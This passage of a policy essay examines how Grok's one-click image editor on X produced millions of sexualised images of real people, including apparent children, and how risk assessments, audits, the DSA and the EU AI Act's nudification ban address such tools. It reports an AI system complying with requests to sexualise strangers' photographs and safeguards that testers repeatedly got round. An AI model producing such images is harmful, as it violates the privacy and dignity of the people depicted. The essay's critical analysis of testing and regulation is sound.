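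Secrecy makes the other problems harder to detect, because outsiders can't tell a careful assessment from a worthless one without seeing the list of impacts, the recommendations, and the company's reasons for any recommendations it rejected. Companies can argue that staff speak more frankly in private and that, as with audits, a full report might help abusers. These are good reasons to remove some details, but not to withhold that core information.

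Even a good assessment usually can't stop a release. BSR calls assessments "typically advisory" and recommends internal committees that can make go/no-go decisions or require changes. Such a committee could stop the release of the photo editor, but its members work for the company that wants to launch it. A law could require a company to delay a feature until it has dealt with the most severe impacts, though somebody would have to judge whether it had. An advisory assessment can still make a difference if it comes early.

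In *Violations in the Shell* (2026), Amnesty International assessed tools such as ChatGPT, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion against human rights law, using academic research, press investigations and the companies' own documents. It concluded that standalone generative AI systems built on unlawful web scraping depend on mass invasions of privacy, and called for a ban on them. If that is right, an assessment of one editing feature comes too late, because the company already violated people's rights when it collected their pictures.

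People disagree about when scraping is unlawful, and the law varies between countries. A ban would also leave much of the deepfake problem in place, because a model trained entirely on licensed photographs could still produce a fake nude of a stranger from a picture a user uploads. Amnesty International's definition also covers only standalone products, so it would exclude an AI editor added to an existing photo app. But the criticism shows that assessors should include the collection of training data in their scope, even if the company regards it as settled.

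### Assessing a model that can do almost anything

It is much easier for assessors to identify who might be harmed by a photo editor than by a general image model, which may end up in thousands of products. BSR thinks it may be impossible, or inappropriate, for a foundation model's developer to address every risk. The developer doesn't know how the model will eventually be used, and a restriction that protects people in one app may block legitimate work in another. A ban on nudity, for example, would suit a school's poster app but not a medical illustration app.

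A developer can foresee the common abuses of its model even if it can't foresee every use. People have used image generators to make fake nude images of women for years, so no developer can plausibly call this unexpected. The developer could assess the abilities that every product built on the model will inherit, such as altering a real person's body or copying a voice, and share the findings with deployers. Each deployer could then assess its own features and customers.

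Small deployers may lack the money or expertise to assess human rights impacts. BSR notes that the companies closest to users are often the least equipped to deal with the risks, and suggests that developers support them. For example, a developer could give deployers a short assessment form for any product that accepts photographs of people, and refuse access to deployers that don't complete it. A developer that publishes the weights can't enforce this requirement, so its own assessment has to cover the model without its safeguards.

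## What did risk assessments miss when Grok's image editing was released?

By the end of 2025, the social network X had written three annual risk assessments required by EU law, using a method that drew on the UN Guiding Principles. According to legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (2026), none of them assessed Grok, the AI chatbot built into X. That winter, X users used Grok to sexualise photographs of real people on a huge scale.

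### From "spicy" mode to one-click editing

xAI, which makes Grok and owns X, promoted sexual content as a feature in 2025. Its "spicy" mode for images and video led consumer groups to ask for an investigation that year. There had already been a clearer warning in May, when 404 Media reported that people on X were replying to women's photographs and asking Grok to remove their clothes. Grok often responded with a picture of the woman in underwear or a bikini.

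In late December Elon Musk, who controls X and xAI, announced a feature that let X users edit any picture on the platform with one click. Users could also send requests to Grok's X account, which posted the results publicly. On 31 December Musk shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and requests surged. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before his post and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. Some of the images showed actresses and musicians, and others showed ordinary users.

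On 8 January X limited image creation through Grok's account to paying users, which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for any user. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The new limits didn't apply to Grok's own app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

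In February, Reuters published a test of the new limits in which nine of its reporters uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another. Grok produced sexualised images for 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, although the reporters often wrote that the person did not consent. With so few requests, the drop could be due to chance.

Wired investigated again in June, and IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reports that such images were still available on Grok's platform. Hutchinson's *X’s Grok chatbot is still generating fake nude images* (2026) reports that users could also still make new fake nudes. These are separate failures, since a company can block new images and still leave old ones online. In September the Canadian Centre for Child Protection found that Grok was still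 generating banned content, according to Hutchinson's *X continues to host CSAM content* (2026). These findings show that the safeguards could still fail, but not how often they did.

### How many sexualised images did Grok make?

The Center for Countering Digital Hate and a New York Times team separately estimated the total. The Center, which had tested image generators before the 2024 US election, published its estimate in *Grok floods X with sexualized images of women and children* (2026).

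| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December–8 January | 31 December–8 January |
| Images Grok posted | 4.6 million | 4.4 million |
| Images analysed | Random sample of 20,000 | 525,000 from 1–7 January |
| What they counted | Sexualised, photorealistic images of anyone | Sexualised images of women |
| Share | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimated total | 3.0 million | 1.8 million |

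The Center's sample also contained 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children. Each image in the sample represents about 231 on X, so the Center estimated a total of 23,338. Because of sampling error, the real number could be from about 19,000 to 28,000. The researchers counted only people who were clearly under 18, so they may have missed some older teenagers.

Vergnolle's statement that Grok produced at least 23,000 CSAM images goes further than the evidence. The Center estimated the number of sexualised images that appear to show children, not the number that a court has found to be CSAM. Its definition of "sexualised" includes any photorealistic picture of a person in underwear or swimwear, which is broader than most legal definitions of CSAM.

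The researchers also had neither the prompts nor the original photographs, so they couldn't tell how many of the three million images showed real people, how many of those people had consented, or how many of the originals were already sexualised. The three million figure is therefore not an estimate of non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) either.

Musk's company sued the Center in 2023 over its collection of data from X. A court dismissed the case, and an appeal was pending in January 2026. The Center is therefore not a neutral party, but the newspaper's own count reached 1.8 million even though it included only images of women.

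X was also slow to delete images that Grok had posted. On 15 January, 29 of the 101 images of children were still public, according to Holyrood's *Grok generated around three million sexualised images this month according to research*.

### Which duties already applied?

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) puts its heaviest duties on platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and X has about twice that many. Each year these companies must assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including illegal content, gender-based violence and harm to fundamental rights or children. They must take reasonable steps to reduce the risks and pay for an independent audit. They must publish the results, though they can remove confidential parts.

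An annual report covering the year to June 2025 could hardly have assessed a button introduced in December 2025. But the DSA also requires an extra assessment before a platform launches any feature likely to have a "critical impact" on the risks covered by the annual reports. TikTok withdrew a rewards programme from the EU after failing to carry out this assessment. X wrote in its 2025 report that all its products went through safety checks before release and that it had a process for these extra assessments.

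Britain's Online Safety Act contains a similar duty. Since March 2025, platforms have had to assess the risk that people will encounter illegal content on their services, and they must do so again before significantly changing a service's design or operation. One-click editing of other people's photographs likely counts as a significant change.

However, both laws mainly regulate the platform that spreads an image, not the developer of the model that makes it. Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction in this case, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026). Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns* explains that the British law covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, searches the web or produces pornography. Different legal duties can therefore apply to the same image editor on X and in a separate app.

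### How X rated the risk

X (2025) described its third assessment in a report covering July 2024 to June 2025. For each type of harm, X rated how likely and how severe it would be without safeguards, and called the result the inherent risk. It then combined that with a rating of its own safeguards to get the residual risk. X judged severity much as a human rights impact assessment does.

| Harm | Likelihood | Severity | Inherent risk | X's rating of its safeguards | Residual risk |
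|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist content | Likely | Very high | Critical | "Defined" | High |
| Illegal hate speech | Almost certain | High | Critical | "Managed" | Medium |
| CSAM | Likely to almost certain | High | High | "Managed" | Low |
| Copyright infringement | Possible | Low | Low | "Defined" | Low |

X rated the risk of CSAM as high before safeguards and "low" after accounting for them, which put CSAM in the same bottom priority tier as copyright infringement.

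X reached that rating partly because it judged the reach of CSAM to be moderate. It based this on how few user reports concerned child sexual exploitation, compared with hate speech or violent content. User reports are a poor measure of this harm because people who seek out abuse images rarely report them, and a child whose photograph someone has edited may never see the result.

The rest of the reduction came from X's confidence in its safeguards. Several of these only match known images, so they can't detect one that Grok has just made. X also listed other detection tools, which might catch some new images, but the published report doesn't show how well they worked. It also omits many figures behind the ratings, such as how many accounts X suspended for child sexual exploitation.

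X said that the spread of generative AI made illegal images more likely, and it promised to apply the same rules to AI-generated images as to any others. But it treated AI as a general trend that might bring more such images to the platform, and it wrote that "no particular incident or external circumstance" had changed the risk of CSAM over the year. If X had assessed Grok itself, it would have had to consider how easily the chatbot could make illegal images, as well as how quickly X could remove them.

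It is less clear whether X broke the law by leaving Grok out. X could argue that Grok is a separate product from another company in the group. Vergnolle examined the legal and technical links between X and Grok and concluded that X should have assessed Grok, either as part of its service or as a related system. The European Commission, which enforces the DSA against the largest platforms, has not yet ruled on this.

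### What did the auditors say?

*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) compared the 2024 audits of 19 large platforms and search engines. Only X received negative conclusions on its management of systemic risks. Its first auditor, FTI Consulting, found that X had not properly examined how its recommendations, moderation, advertising and use of data affected those risks. X told FTI that it had assessed its data practices separately, but couldn't produce the document.

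Most of the other auditors checked whether a company had a documented process and generally gave positive conclusions. Several recommended clearer internal rules on when a new feature needs an extra assessment, but didn't say whether a particular feature should have had one.

X declined to follow FTI's recommendations on systemic risk, arguing that the Commission was already investigating the same duties and might reach different conclusions. The next year it replaced FTI with BDO. Albert notes that only one other of the 19 companies changed auditors. The law allows such changes, and other EU audit rules even require them periodically. But FTI had been critical of X, and BDO's industry group advises auditors not to give opinions on matters under investigation.

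BDO followed that advice in *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* (2025), which gave no conclusion on whether X had properly assessed and reduced its systemic risks. The Commission was investigating X's compliance with these and several other duties, and BDO said it couldn't see all the evidence behind those investigations. BDO's overall opinion was "Negative", but it said the opinion would have been "Positive with comments" without the duties under investigation.

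In the year before the scandal, no auditor gave an opinion on the quality of X's risk assessment. Auditors' caution is understandable, because a regulator might later contradict them and expose them to legal claims. But the Commission had opened its investigation in December 2023, and if auditors stay silent until a case ends, a slow investigation can protect a platform from the criticism it most needs.

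Outside researchers have had trouble studying what the risk assessments missed. Oliver Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into non-consensual sexual images.

### Would better checks have caught the problem?

A model card would probably have made little difference, because the same group of companies built the model and ran the platform, so there was no outside deployer to inform. xAI would still have had to write down what the editor did with a photograph of a stranger, and regulators could have compared that statement with what happened. But a company willing to advertise a "spicy" mode might have published an accurate card and released the editor anyway.

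Pre-release testing would have revealed almost immediately that Grok's image editor produced sexualised images of people, because users needed only a photograph and a plain request. Even if the editor had obeyed only one such request in ten, fifty attempts would have had a 99.5% chance of producing at least one sexualised image. Testers could have used photographs of consenting adults without breaking the laws on child sexual abuse material, and the results would have given good reason to worry that the editor would sexualise children too.

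But testers might not have counted those images as failures. X did not announce a ban on putting real people in bikinis until 14 January, after two weeks of public anger. A tester who followed the earlier rules could have recorded a bikini picture of a stranger as a success. It is also unclear who would have done this testing, since Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, according to internal documents reported by the Washington Post and cited by Vergnolle.

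BDO's yearly DSA audit covered the period up to 30 June 2025, six months before the surge, and the next audit would normally come months after it. BDO could still have asked why X had left Grok out of its risk assessment, but it gave no opinion on that assessment. An auditor with access to the editor before release could have tested it and published a warning, but the DSA doesn't provide for such audits, and its auditors cannot delay a launch.

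A human rights impact assessment is the check most likely to have challenged the feature itself. The assessors would have asked why one person should be able to alter another's photograph without permission, and X could have limited the editor to users' own pictures. X already used some of the right concepts, such as whether a harm is reversible, but it did not seriously consult the people at risk. The outside engagement it described consisted largely of training sessions, meetings and free advertising for charities and public bodies. Some of those organisations work on child protection or help victims of NCII, so X already knew groups it could have consulted.

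But if the assessors had recommended dropping the feature, Musk could have ignored them.

### Where do the cases stand?

In January 2026 the European Commission opened an investigation into whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's functions to its platform. The Commission is also examining whether X sent it a risk assessment before release, according to a Commission statement carried by IT-Online. At the same time, it extended an older investigation to cover more of X's recommendation systems, the European Audiovisual Observatory reports.

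Ofcom had opened its own case on 12 January. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) reports that Ofcom is examining, among other things, whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes. In February Ofcom announced a "behavioural audit", in which its staff would use accounts and devices it controlled to see how X and Grok behaved. This resembles the uninvited testing by NewsGuard and AI Forensics, but Ofcom can also demand information from the company.

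On 14 October Ofcom narrowed its investigation of X to concentrate on illegal content, including intimate images and CSAM, according to *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company and its compliance with duties* (2026). Ofcom had found that some accounts could see pornography without proving their age. After X fixed this, Ofcom set aside the duties that protect children from harmful content. The investigation still covers X's duty to assess the risk of illegal content.

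| Case | Main issue | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| European Commission | Whether X assessed and reduced the risks of Grok, including before release | Still open; a fine could reach 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Ofcom | Whether X met its duties on illegal content | Still open; no provisional finding as of 14 October; a fine could reach £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater |
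| Lawsuits against xAI | Whether xAI is liable for images Grok made | Allegations include training on CSAM and missing "industry-standard guardrails" |
| French prosecutors | Whether Musk encouraged the controversy to raise X's value | A suspicion that Le Monde reported in March |

The writer Ashley St. Clair was one of the first people to sue, filing in New York in January over sexualised images of her that Grok had made. xAI countersued, arguing that its terms of service required her to sue in Texas. In December Vergnolle still described the claims about missing safeguards and CSAM in the training data as accusations.

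Authorities in California and Britain's data protection regulator have also opened inquiries, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. It reports that X rejected the allegations and said it had stopped users from making explicit edits. X says it has "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation and non-consensual nudity, but this is less convincing because the later tests did not find that its new safeguards worked.

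X has settled other disputes with the same regulators, which can make the Grok cases look further along than they are. The Commission fined X €120 million in December 2025 for breaking transparency rules. MediaPost's *EU Approves X Action Plan To Reverse Violations Of DSA* (2026) reports that the Commission approved a plan from X in July. That plan probably concerned the transparency violations. In May, Ofcom accepted commitments from X on terrorist content and hate speech.

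### Was assessment what was missing?

Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more AI rules or should enforce the ones it has. She thinks Grok's safeguards "were removed, or never built, in the name of speed, edginess, and market value". On this view, requiring more paperwork from X would not have changed the outcome.

X had public warnings for months, and the danger was obvious to anyone who tried Grok's image editor. Musk helped to popularise its bikini pictures. The number of images fell sharply when X restricted Grok's account on 8 January, so the company could have done at least that on the first day. It had a commercial reason to wait. On 6 January its head of product celebrated record engagement on X, though he didn't mention the images.

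Reuters, Wired and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection all found problems after X had promised to fix them. Outsiders can't tell whether these later failures happened because xAI didn't try very hard or because reliable filters are difficult to build once a product accepts photographs of real people. Even if such filters are that difficult to build, xAI could have refused to edit photographs of people at all.

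Regulators had the power to act on poor assessments before Grok's editor existed, and the Commission has since used that power against other companies. It fined the shopping platform Temu €200 million, partly because Temu had relied on general information about online shopping instead of examining its own service (Sarah K, 2026, *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, post for the Center for Countering Digital Hate). X made a similar mistake when it discussed generative AI in general and left out Grok.

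That precedent is also the best argument for keeping the duty to assess. Showing that X launched a risky feature without assessing it is much simpler than showing that X was responsible for illegal images, which may require a regulator to examine what individual pictures show and whether the people in them consented. The duty therefore gives regulators something to enforce, even if X would have learned nothing new from the assessment.

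Enforcement has been slow, though not unusually so. The Commission opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and took more than two and a half years to reach preliminary findings, compared with about ten months so far for Grok. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 3 December 2026) reports the preliminary finding that Meta inadequately assessed the risk of scam advertisements, including ones with AI-generated impersonations of public figures. Investigators need time to collect evidence and let the company respond. The Commission also faces pressure from the US government, which objects to how the EU regulates American platforms.

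Keeping risk reports secret makes it harder for outsiders to catch what they omit. In May 2026, the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, decided that the European Commission had been wrong to refuse access to a risk report by X without examining its contents, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman confirms maladministration by Commission*. The complaint began in 2024. If the full reports had been public, researchers could have pointed out much earlier that they left out Grok.

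Grok posted more than four million images in nine days, faster than any investigation could have finished. A large fine might make X and its competitors more careful next time, but to protect the people in these photographs, regulators would have had to demand X's assessment before the editor went live and credibly threaten to stop the launch if the assessment was inadequate. The DSA already required the assessment, but it didn't require X to wait for approval.

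## What does the law now require of developers?

A developer that releases an image editor like Grok's in the EU can be investigated for a missing risk assessment, and can now also fall under a ban in the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Since 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that create non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) or child sexual abuse material (CSAM). General image tools are exempt if they have adequate safeguards. The Act doesn't require anyone to test those safeguards, but a developer that hasn't tested them will find it hard to show that they are adequate.

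### What does the EU ban cover?

The European Parliament approved the ban in June by 423 votes to 57, as part of a package of changes to the AI Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reprints the new provisions, points (ba) and (bb) of Article 5(1).

Point (ba) covers realistic images, video and audio that show an identifiable person's intimate parts, or show the person engaged in sexually explicit activity. It applies unless the person has explicitly consented to "that generation or manipulation", so having posed for a nude photograph does not count as consent to a fake one. Point (bb) covers CSAM, including entirely synthetic material.

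The definition of intimate parts is narrow. The recitals of the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), list the genitals, pubic area, anus, exposed buttocks and exposed female breasts. (Recitals explain a law's purpose, and courts use them to interpret it.) They leave out partly nude pictures that show none of these. The ban would therefore probably not have covered most of the bikini pictures of adults that Grok posted in January, even though Grok drew more public attention to the problem than any of the small undressing sites, as Köver (2026) points out in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*. Other laws may still apply to those pictures.

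The ban also excludes cartoons and edits that leave the nudity in an existing picture unchanged, such as a new background. It does not cover most other harms of synthetic media either, such as a cloned voice used to demand a ransom or a fake photograph of a ballot box in a dumpster, because these are not intimate images.

### How does the safeguards test work?

For this ban, the provider is whoever puts the finished system on the market, so a small company that builds a photo app on someone else's model is also a provider. Under Article 5(1a), a provider breaks the law in either of two situations.

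The prohibition applies in two cases. In the first, the system's intended purpose is to make the forbidden material. In the second, the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of how the system works, without significant technical modification, and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. The safeguards must reliably prevent that outcome, and the provider must correct any misuse that it observes or that others report.

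Here is how the test would probably apply to some typical products:

| Product | Likely result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A website that offers to undress anyone in a photograph | Banned | This is its intended purpose |
| A photo editor that undresses a stranger on a plain request | Banned | Anyone can repeat the result, and nothing prevents it |
| A photo editor with good filters, which one user defeats with a new trick | Lawful, if the provider then fixes the weakness | The safeguards were adequate for the misuse it could foresee |
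| A service that makes nude images of consenting adults | Lawful, if it can reliably prove consent | The ban covers only images made without consent |
| An editor that puts a stranger in a bikini | Outside the ban, if the stranger is an adult | The picture shows no intimate parts |
| An open-weight model that can fake a nude of a particular woman only after fine-tuning | Unclear | It depends on what counts as "significant technical modification" |

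The last case matters a lot because teaching a model someone's face takes little time and effort. An engineer might call that a trivial change, but the developer's lawyer could reply that the user has trained a component that the original model did not contain.

Businesses that use AI systems have a lighter duty. A deployer breaks the ban only by using a system for the purpose of making the forbidden material, so a designer who makes posters with a poorly safeguarded editor does not break it. Stanciuc writes that the ban also covers anyone who uses an app to make such images, but that seems too broad, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A teenager who uses an app at home to make a nude image of a classmate would probably fall under criminal law instead.

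### Why would a developer need to test?

A provider that never checked for misuse can still fall under the ban, because the standard is whether the outcome was reasonably foreseeable, not whether the provider actually foresaw it. After years of undressing apps, almost any company that accepts photographs of people should expect someone to try to create nude images from them.

People find out by experiment whether an outcome is reproducible, but the Act doesn't specify how often a request must succeed to count. If a request for a fake nude works one time in 50 in testing, a user who repeats it 100 times has an 87% chance of getting at least one (1 − 0.98^100). That sounds reproducible from the victim's point of view, but a developer could argue that a request which fails 98% of the time is not.

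Under the recitals, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the forbidden material. Legislators' examples include cleaning training data, training models to refuse requests, filtering prompts and outputs, restricting usage and giving people a way to report abuse. A company needs failure rates, not just a description of these measures, to demonstrate that they work. The rates should preferably come from testers who tried to get around the measures. The company also has to keep testing after release, because the duty to correct misuse covers newly discovered ways around the filters.

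However, the company can choose its own prompts, use only its own staff and keep the results private. An in-house test with 50 easy requests might be poor evidence, but nothing in these provisions tells a company how many would be enough. Nor do they require an independent audit or a human rights impact assessment. (The AI Act has a separate assessment of fundamental rights, in Article 27, but it normally won't apply to image generators.)

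The ban allows some testing. Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, reproduces the rule that the Act does not apply to research and testing before a system reaches the market. Testers must still obey other laws. For CSAM, EU legislators accepted that red-teaming to check compliance can be legitimate, but only where national law provides a defence for it. A developer in a country without such a defence could comply with the AI Act and still be prosecuted for a test image. Britain plans a defence for authorised testers that addresses the same problem, but it would not apply in the EU.

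The European Commission's press release *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* announced draft guidelines on how the bans work, with feedback open until 8 January 2027. The Commission published the draft on the day the bans took effect, too late for companies to use it when preparing their products. Even the final version won't bind a court. The new guidelines will complement earlier ones, which the Commission's announcement, *Commission publishes guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, describes as non-binding, with authoritative interpretation left to the EU's Court of Justice. A developer may have to wait for a judgment to know for certain whether a 1% failure rate is acceptable.

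### Nine of the ten biggest sites were still online

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis and Shultz, 2026) reports that nine of the ten most-visited undressing sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the morning the ban began. The ten had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October and more than 38 million worldwide.

The two journalists tested ten sites with a photorealistic AI-generated image to avoid violating a real person's privacy. None of the sites rejected the image because of its content. Eight began to undress it and six showed a nude result, all without payment. The sites' main safeguard seemed to be a checkbox or pop-up where users confirm that they have the pictured person's consent. That is unlikely to satisfy the law. For systems intended to make intimate images, the recitals call for a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the consent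 of the person shown, and a ticked box records only what the uploader claims.

The test can't quite prove that the sites break the ban, because the woman in the picture didn't exist. A site could conceivably recognise real people and block requests to undress them, though nothing suggests that any of these sites do. Mantzarlis therefore proposes that regulators either get full access to how the sites process photographs or set up a legal safe harbour for tests with donated real images.

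NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (2026) reports the same nine-in-ten result from research commissioned by Green members of the European Parliament. This is probably not independent confirmation, because the visitor figures match and Shultz also works with Agora Digitale Transformation, the German think tank that did the analysis. Only one site, governed by Estonian law, appeared to have gone offline. Lena Schilling, an Austrian Green politician targeted by deepfakes, compared a ban that nobody enforces to a speed limit without speed cameras.

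Her complaint came within about a day of the deadline, too early to judge enforcement. But the companies behind these sites had months of notice, and their products are the easiest case under the law. The ten sites are only part of the market. *Mapping the Nudify Tools Ecosystem* (2026), by ISD, a think tank that studies online harms, counted 181 websites that offer to undress people in photographs, with more than 40 million unique visitors a month. It found that weak oversight of app stores and payment systems, and the business's spread across borders, undermine current responses.

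### Who enforces the ban?

National market surveillance authorities are the main enforcers (Kitson, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). In Germany, the enforcer is the Federal Network Agency, which has received more than 40 new posts for its AI duties, according to Köver. Ireland's AI Office was only five months old when the ban began.

The European Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It also supervises AI systems built into very large online platforms. Grok therefore falls under the AI Office. National authorities supervise anonymous undressing sites that run on someone else's open-weight model, so they will get many of the cases in which the owner is hardest to find. Mantzarlis found at least two sites that sent photographs to a model they labelled Qwen,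 an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

A fine can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, Jarovsky notes, the limit is the lower of the two. A small company with an annual turnover of €3 million could be fined at most €210,000. It may earn more than that from the site in a few months, so orders to withdraw the product and pressure on the companies it depends on could matter more.

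The European Commission says that individuals and organisations can enforce the bans directly in court. Victims can also complain to the authorities, and the Commission has set up a complaint form for systems that the AI Office supervises.

The Commission also pressed distributors from the first day. It used the Digital Services Act (DSA), the law behind its Grok investigation, to demand information from Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta on whether they had properly assessed the risk of undressing apps spreading through their services, and what they had done about it.

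Some businesses help people find undressing tools without running one. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found 22 members on "gateway" pages, which put a link to an undressing tool beside a politician's biography or portrait. The headline finding, that one in six women members is "depicted in or associated with" deepfake pornography, includes these pages and old search results. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated images that were still online. But the gateway pages are a gap in the ban, because a page of links isn't an AI system. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover such pages and the misuse of open-weight models, and want app stores, payment companies and web hosts to have duties of their own.

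### Can the ban reach open models?

According to Köver, a person who deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, becomes responsible for the result as a new system. This answers a concern of the digital rights group AlgorithmWatch, which had warned that making open-source developers liable for every misuse by others would paralyse independent research and leave the market to a few large corporations.

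The rule is fair to developers who released a reasonably safe model, but enforcement depends on finding the person who changed the model. Someone who uploads an undressing adapter under a false name has little reason to fear a fine. The Next Web argues that bans aimed at apps miss the models underneath, since a model on Hugging Face may have neither a product name nor a download page for consumers. This is too pessimistic about tools hosted on Hugging Face and used in a browser, because they look much like any other app. The argument is more convincing for a file of model weights, which does nothing until somebody builds a system around it.

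The original developer still has some responsibility. Legislators wrote that corrective measures should be reasonable for the particular system and how its provider released it, and gave open-source release as an example. A developer could publish a safer version, warn the sites that host the old one, and add the successful attack to its tests for the next model.

### What must developers of general-purpose models do?

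The AI Act's second set of duties, for developers of general-purpose models, looks more like the documentation and testing that Gregory asked for. These duties apply to companies that put their models on the EU market, wherever they are based, as Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The Commission's guidelines treat large text-to-image and text-to-video models as general-purpose, so a dedicated image generator can qualify.

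Every such developer has to write technical documentation for the AI Office, covering how it trained and tested the model, and give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and can't do. It also has to have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, like the one SpaceXAI published for Grok 4.5. The public therefore sees the training summary but not necessarily any test results. Developers of open-source models are exempt from the duties to write documentation and inform companies that build on the model, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

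Developers of models with systemic risk must also evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. A large multimodal model that also makes images may well exceed that figure. Many specialised image generators probably fall below it, though they may be just as good at making fake nude images of a classmate.

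Even for a model above the threshold, the tests may not cover intimate images. Most leading developers rely on a voluntary code of practice to show that they meet these duties. Under the code, every signatory must assess four risks: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over AI, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The code lists non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material among the examples of risks a developer should consider when deciding what else to assess.

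The code allows a developer to decide that non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII) is not a systemic risk. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and people have made fake nudes with much weaker models for years. But the definition also covers large-scale harm to fundamental rights, and Grok posted millions of sexualised images in under two weeks. The better reading is probably that a widely used model can pose a systemic risk of NCII when it makes the abuse much easier or more common.

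The code's rules on outside evaluators are also limited, because no outsider has to test for NCII if the developer doesn't count it as a systemic risk. For each systemic risk, signatories must have qualified independent evaluators test the model, unless it is at least as safe as a model that has already passed or they have searched for a suitable evaluator and found none. They must also give some outside researchers free access after release and promise not to retaliate against those who follow the rules. These requirements improve on a system in which the developer decides whether to invite anyone.

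The code also requires signatories to decide who within the company oversees risk, who owns it, who supports and monitors the work, and who provides assurance that it is adequate, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). They must give those people enough staff, money and computing power. This rule would have been a reason to question whether Grok's tiny safety team was large enough.

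Since 2 August 2026, the AI Office has been able to enforce developers' duties for general-purpose models. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations and ask for corrections. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Fines for breaches can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

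In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, Martino Lena (2026) argues that access to documents isn't enough, because developers still partly decide what "safe" means, which evaluation is conclusive and when to stop testing. She proposes a public classification of these choices, which would make them visible without dictating them. For an image generator, such a record might show that the developer counted bikini edits as permitted output, or stopped testing after 200 prompts. The developer could still make a bad choice, but the AI Office would know what to ask about.

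### The duty to mark output

Providers must also mark synthetic images, audio, video and text in a machine-readable way. Systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to comply. The Commission had proposed February 2027, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The duty doesn't apply to tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially alter the user's material. Marking a fake nude doesn't exempt the system that made it from the ban.

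### What do the United States and China require?

No general US federal law requires a company to test an image generator before release. The main federal law on non-consensual intimate images, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish them, whether real or synthetic. Platforms where users share content must remove them within 48 hours of a valid request. Shultz and colleagues point out that Britain also has a 48-hour rule, while EU law sets no fixed deadline. The US removal rule helps a victim who has found the image and knows where to report it, but it doesn't address why the image was so easy to make.

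California and New York regulate the developers of the most advanced models. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model. The report must say how much outside evaluators were involved, but a developer may report that none were. New York's RAISE Act is similar and was due to take effect in January 2027. Both laws focus on catastrophes, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills more than 50 people, and fake intimate images don't qualify, regardless of how many a model produces.

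Another, more relevant Californian law requires developers of generative AI, including image generators, to publish a summary of the datasets they train on. A reader might learn from the summary that a dataset contains personal information, but the developer doesn't have to release the images for anyone to check.

China requires the most before release. A company that offers the public a generative AI service capable of influencing public opinion must complete a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator. Under separate rules on "deep synthesis", services that edit faces or voices must remind users to get the consent of the person concerned.

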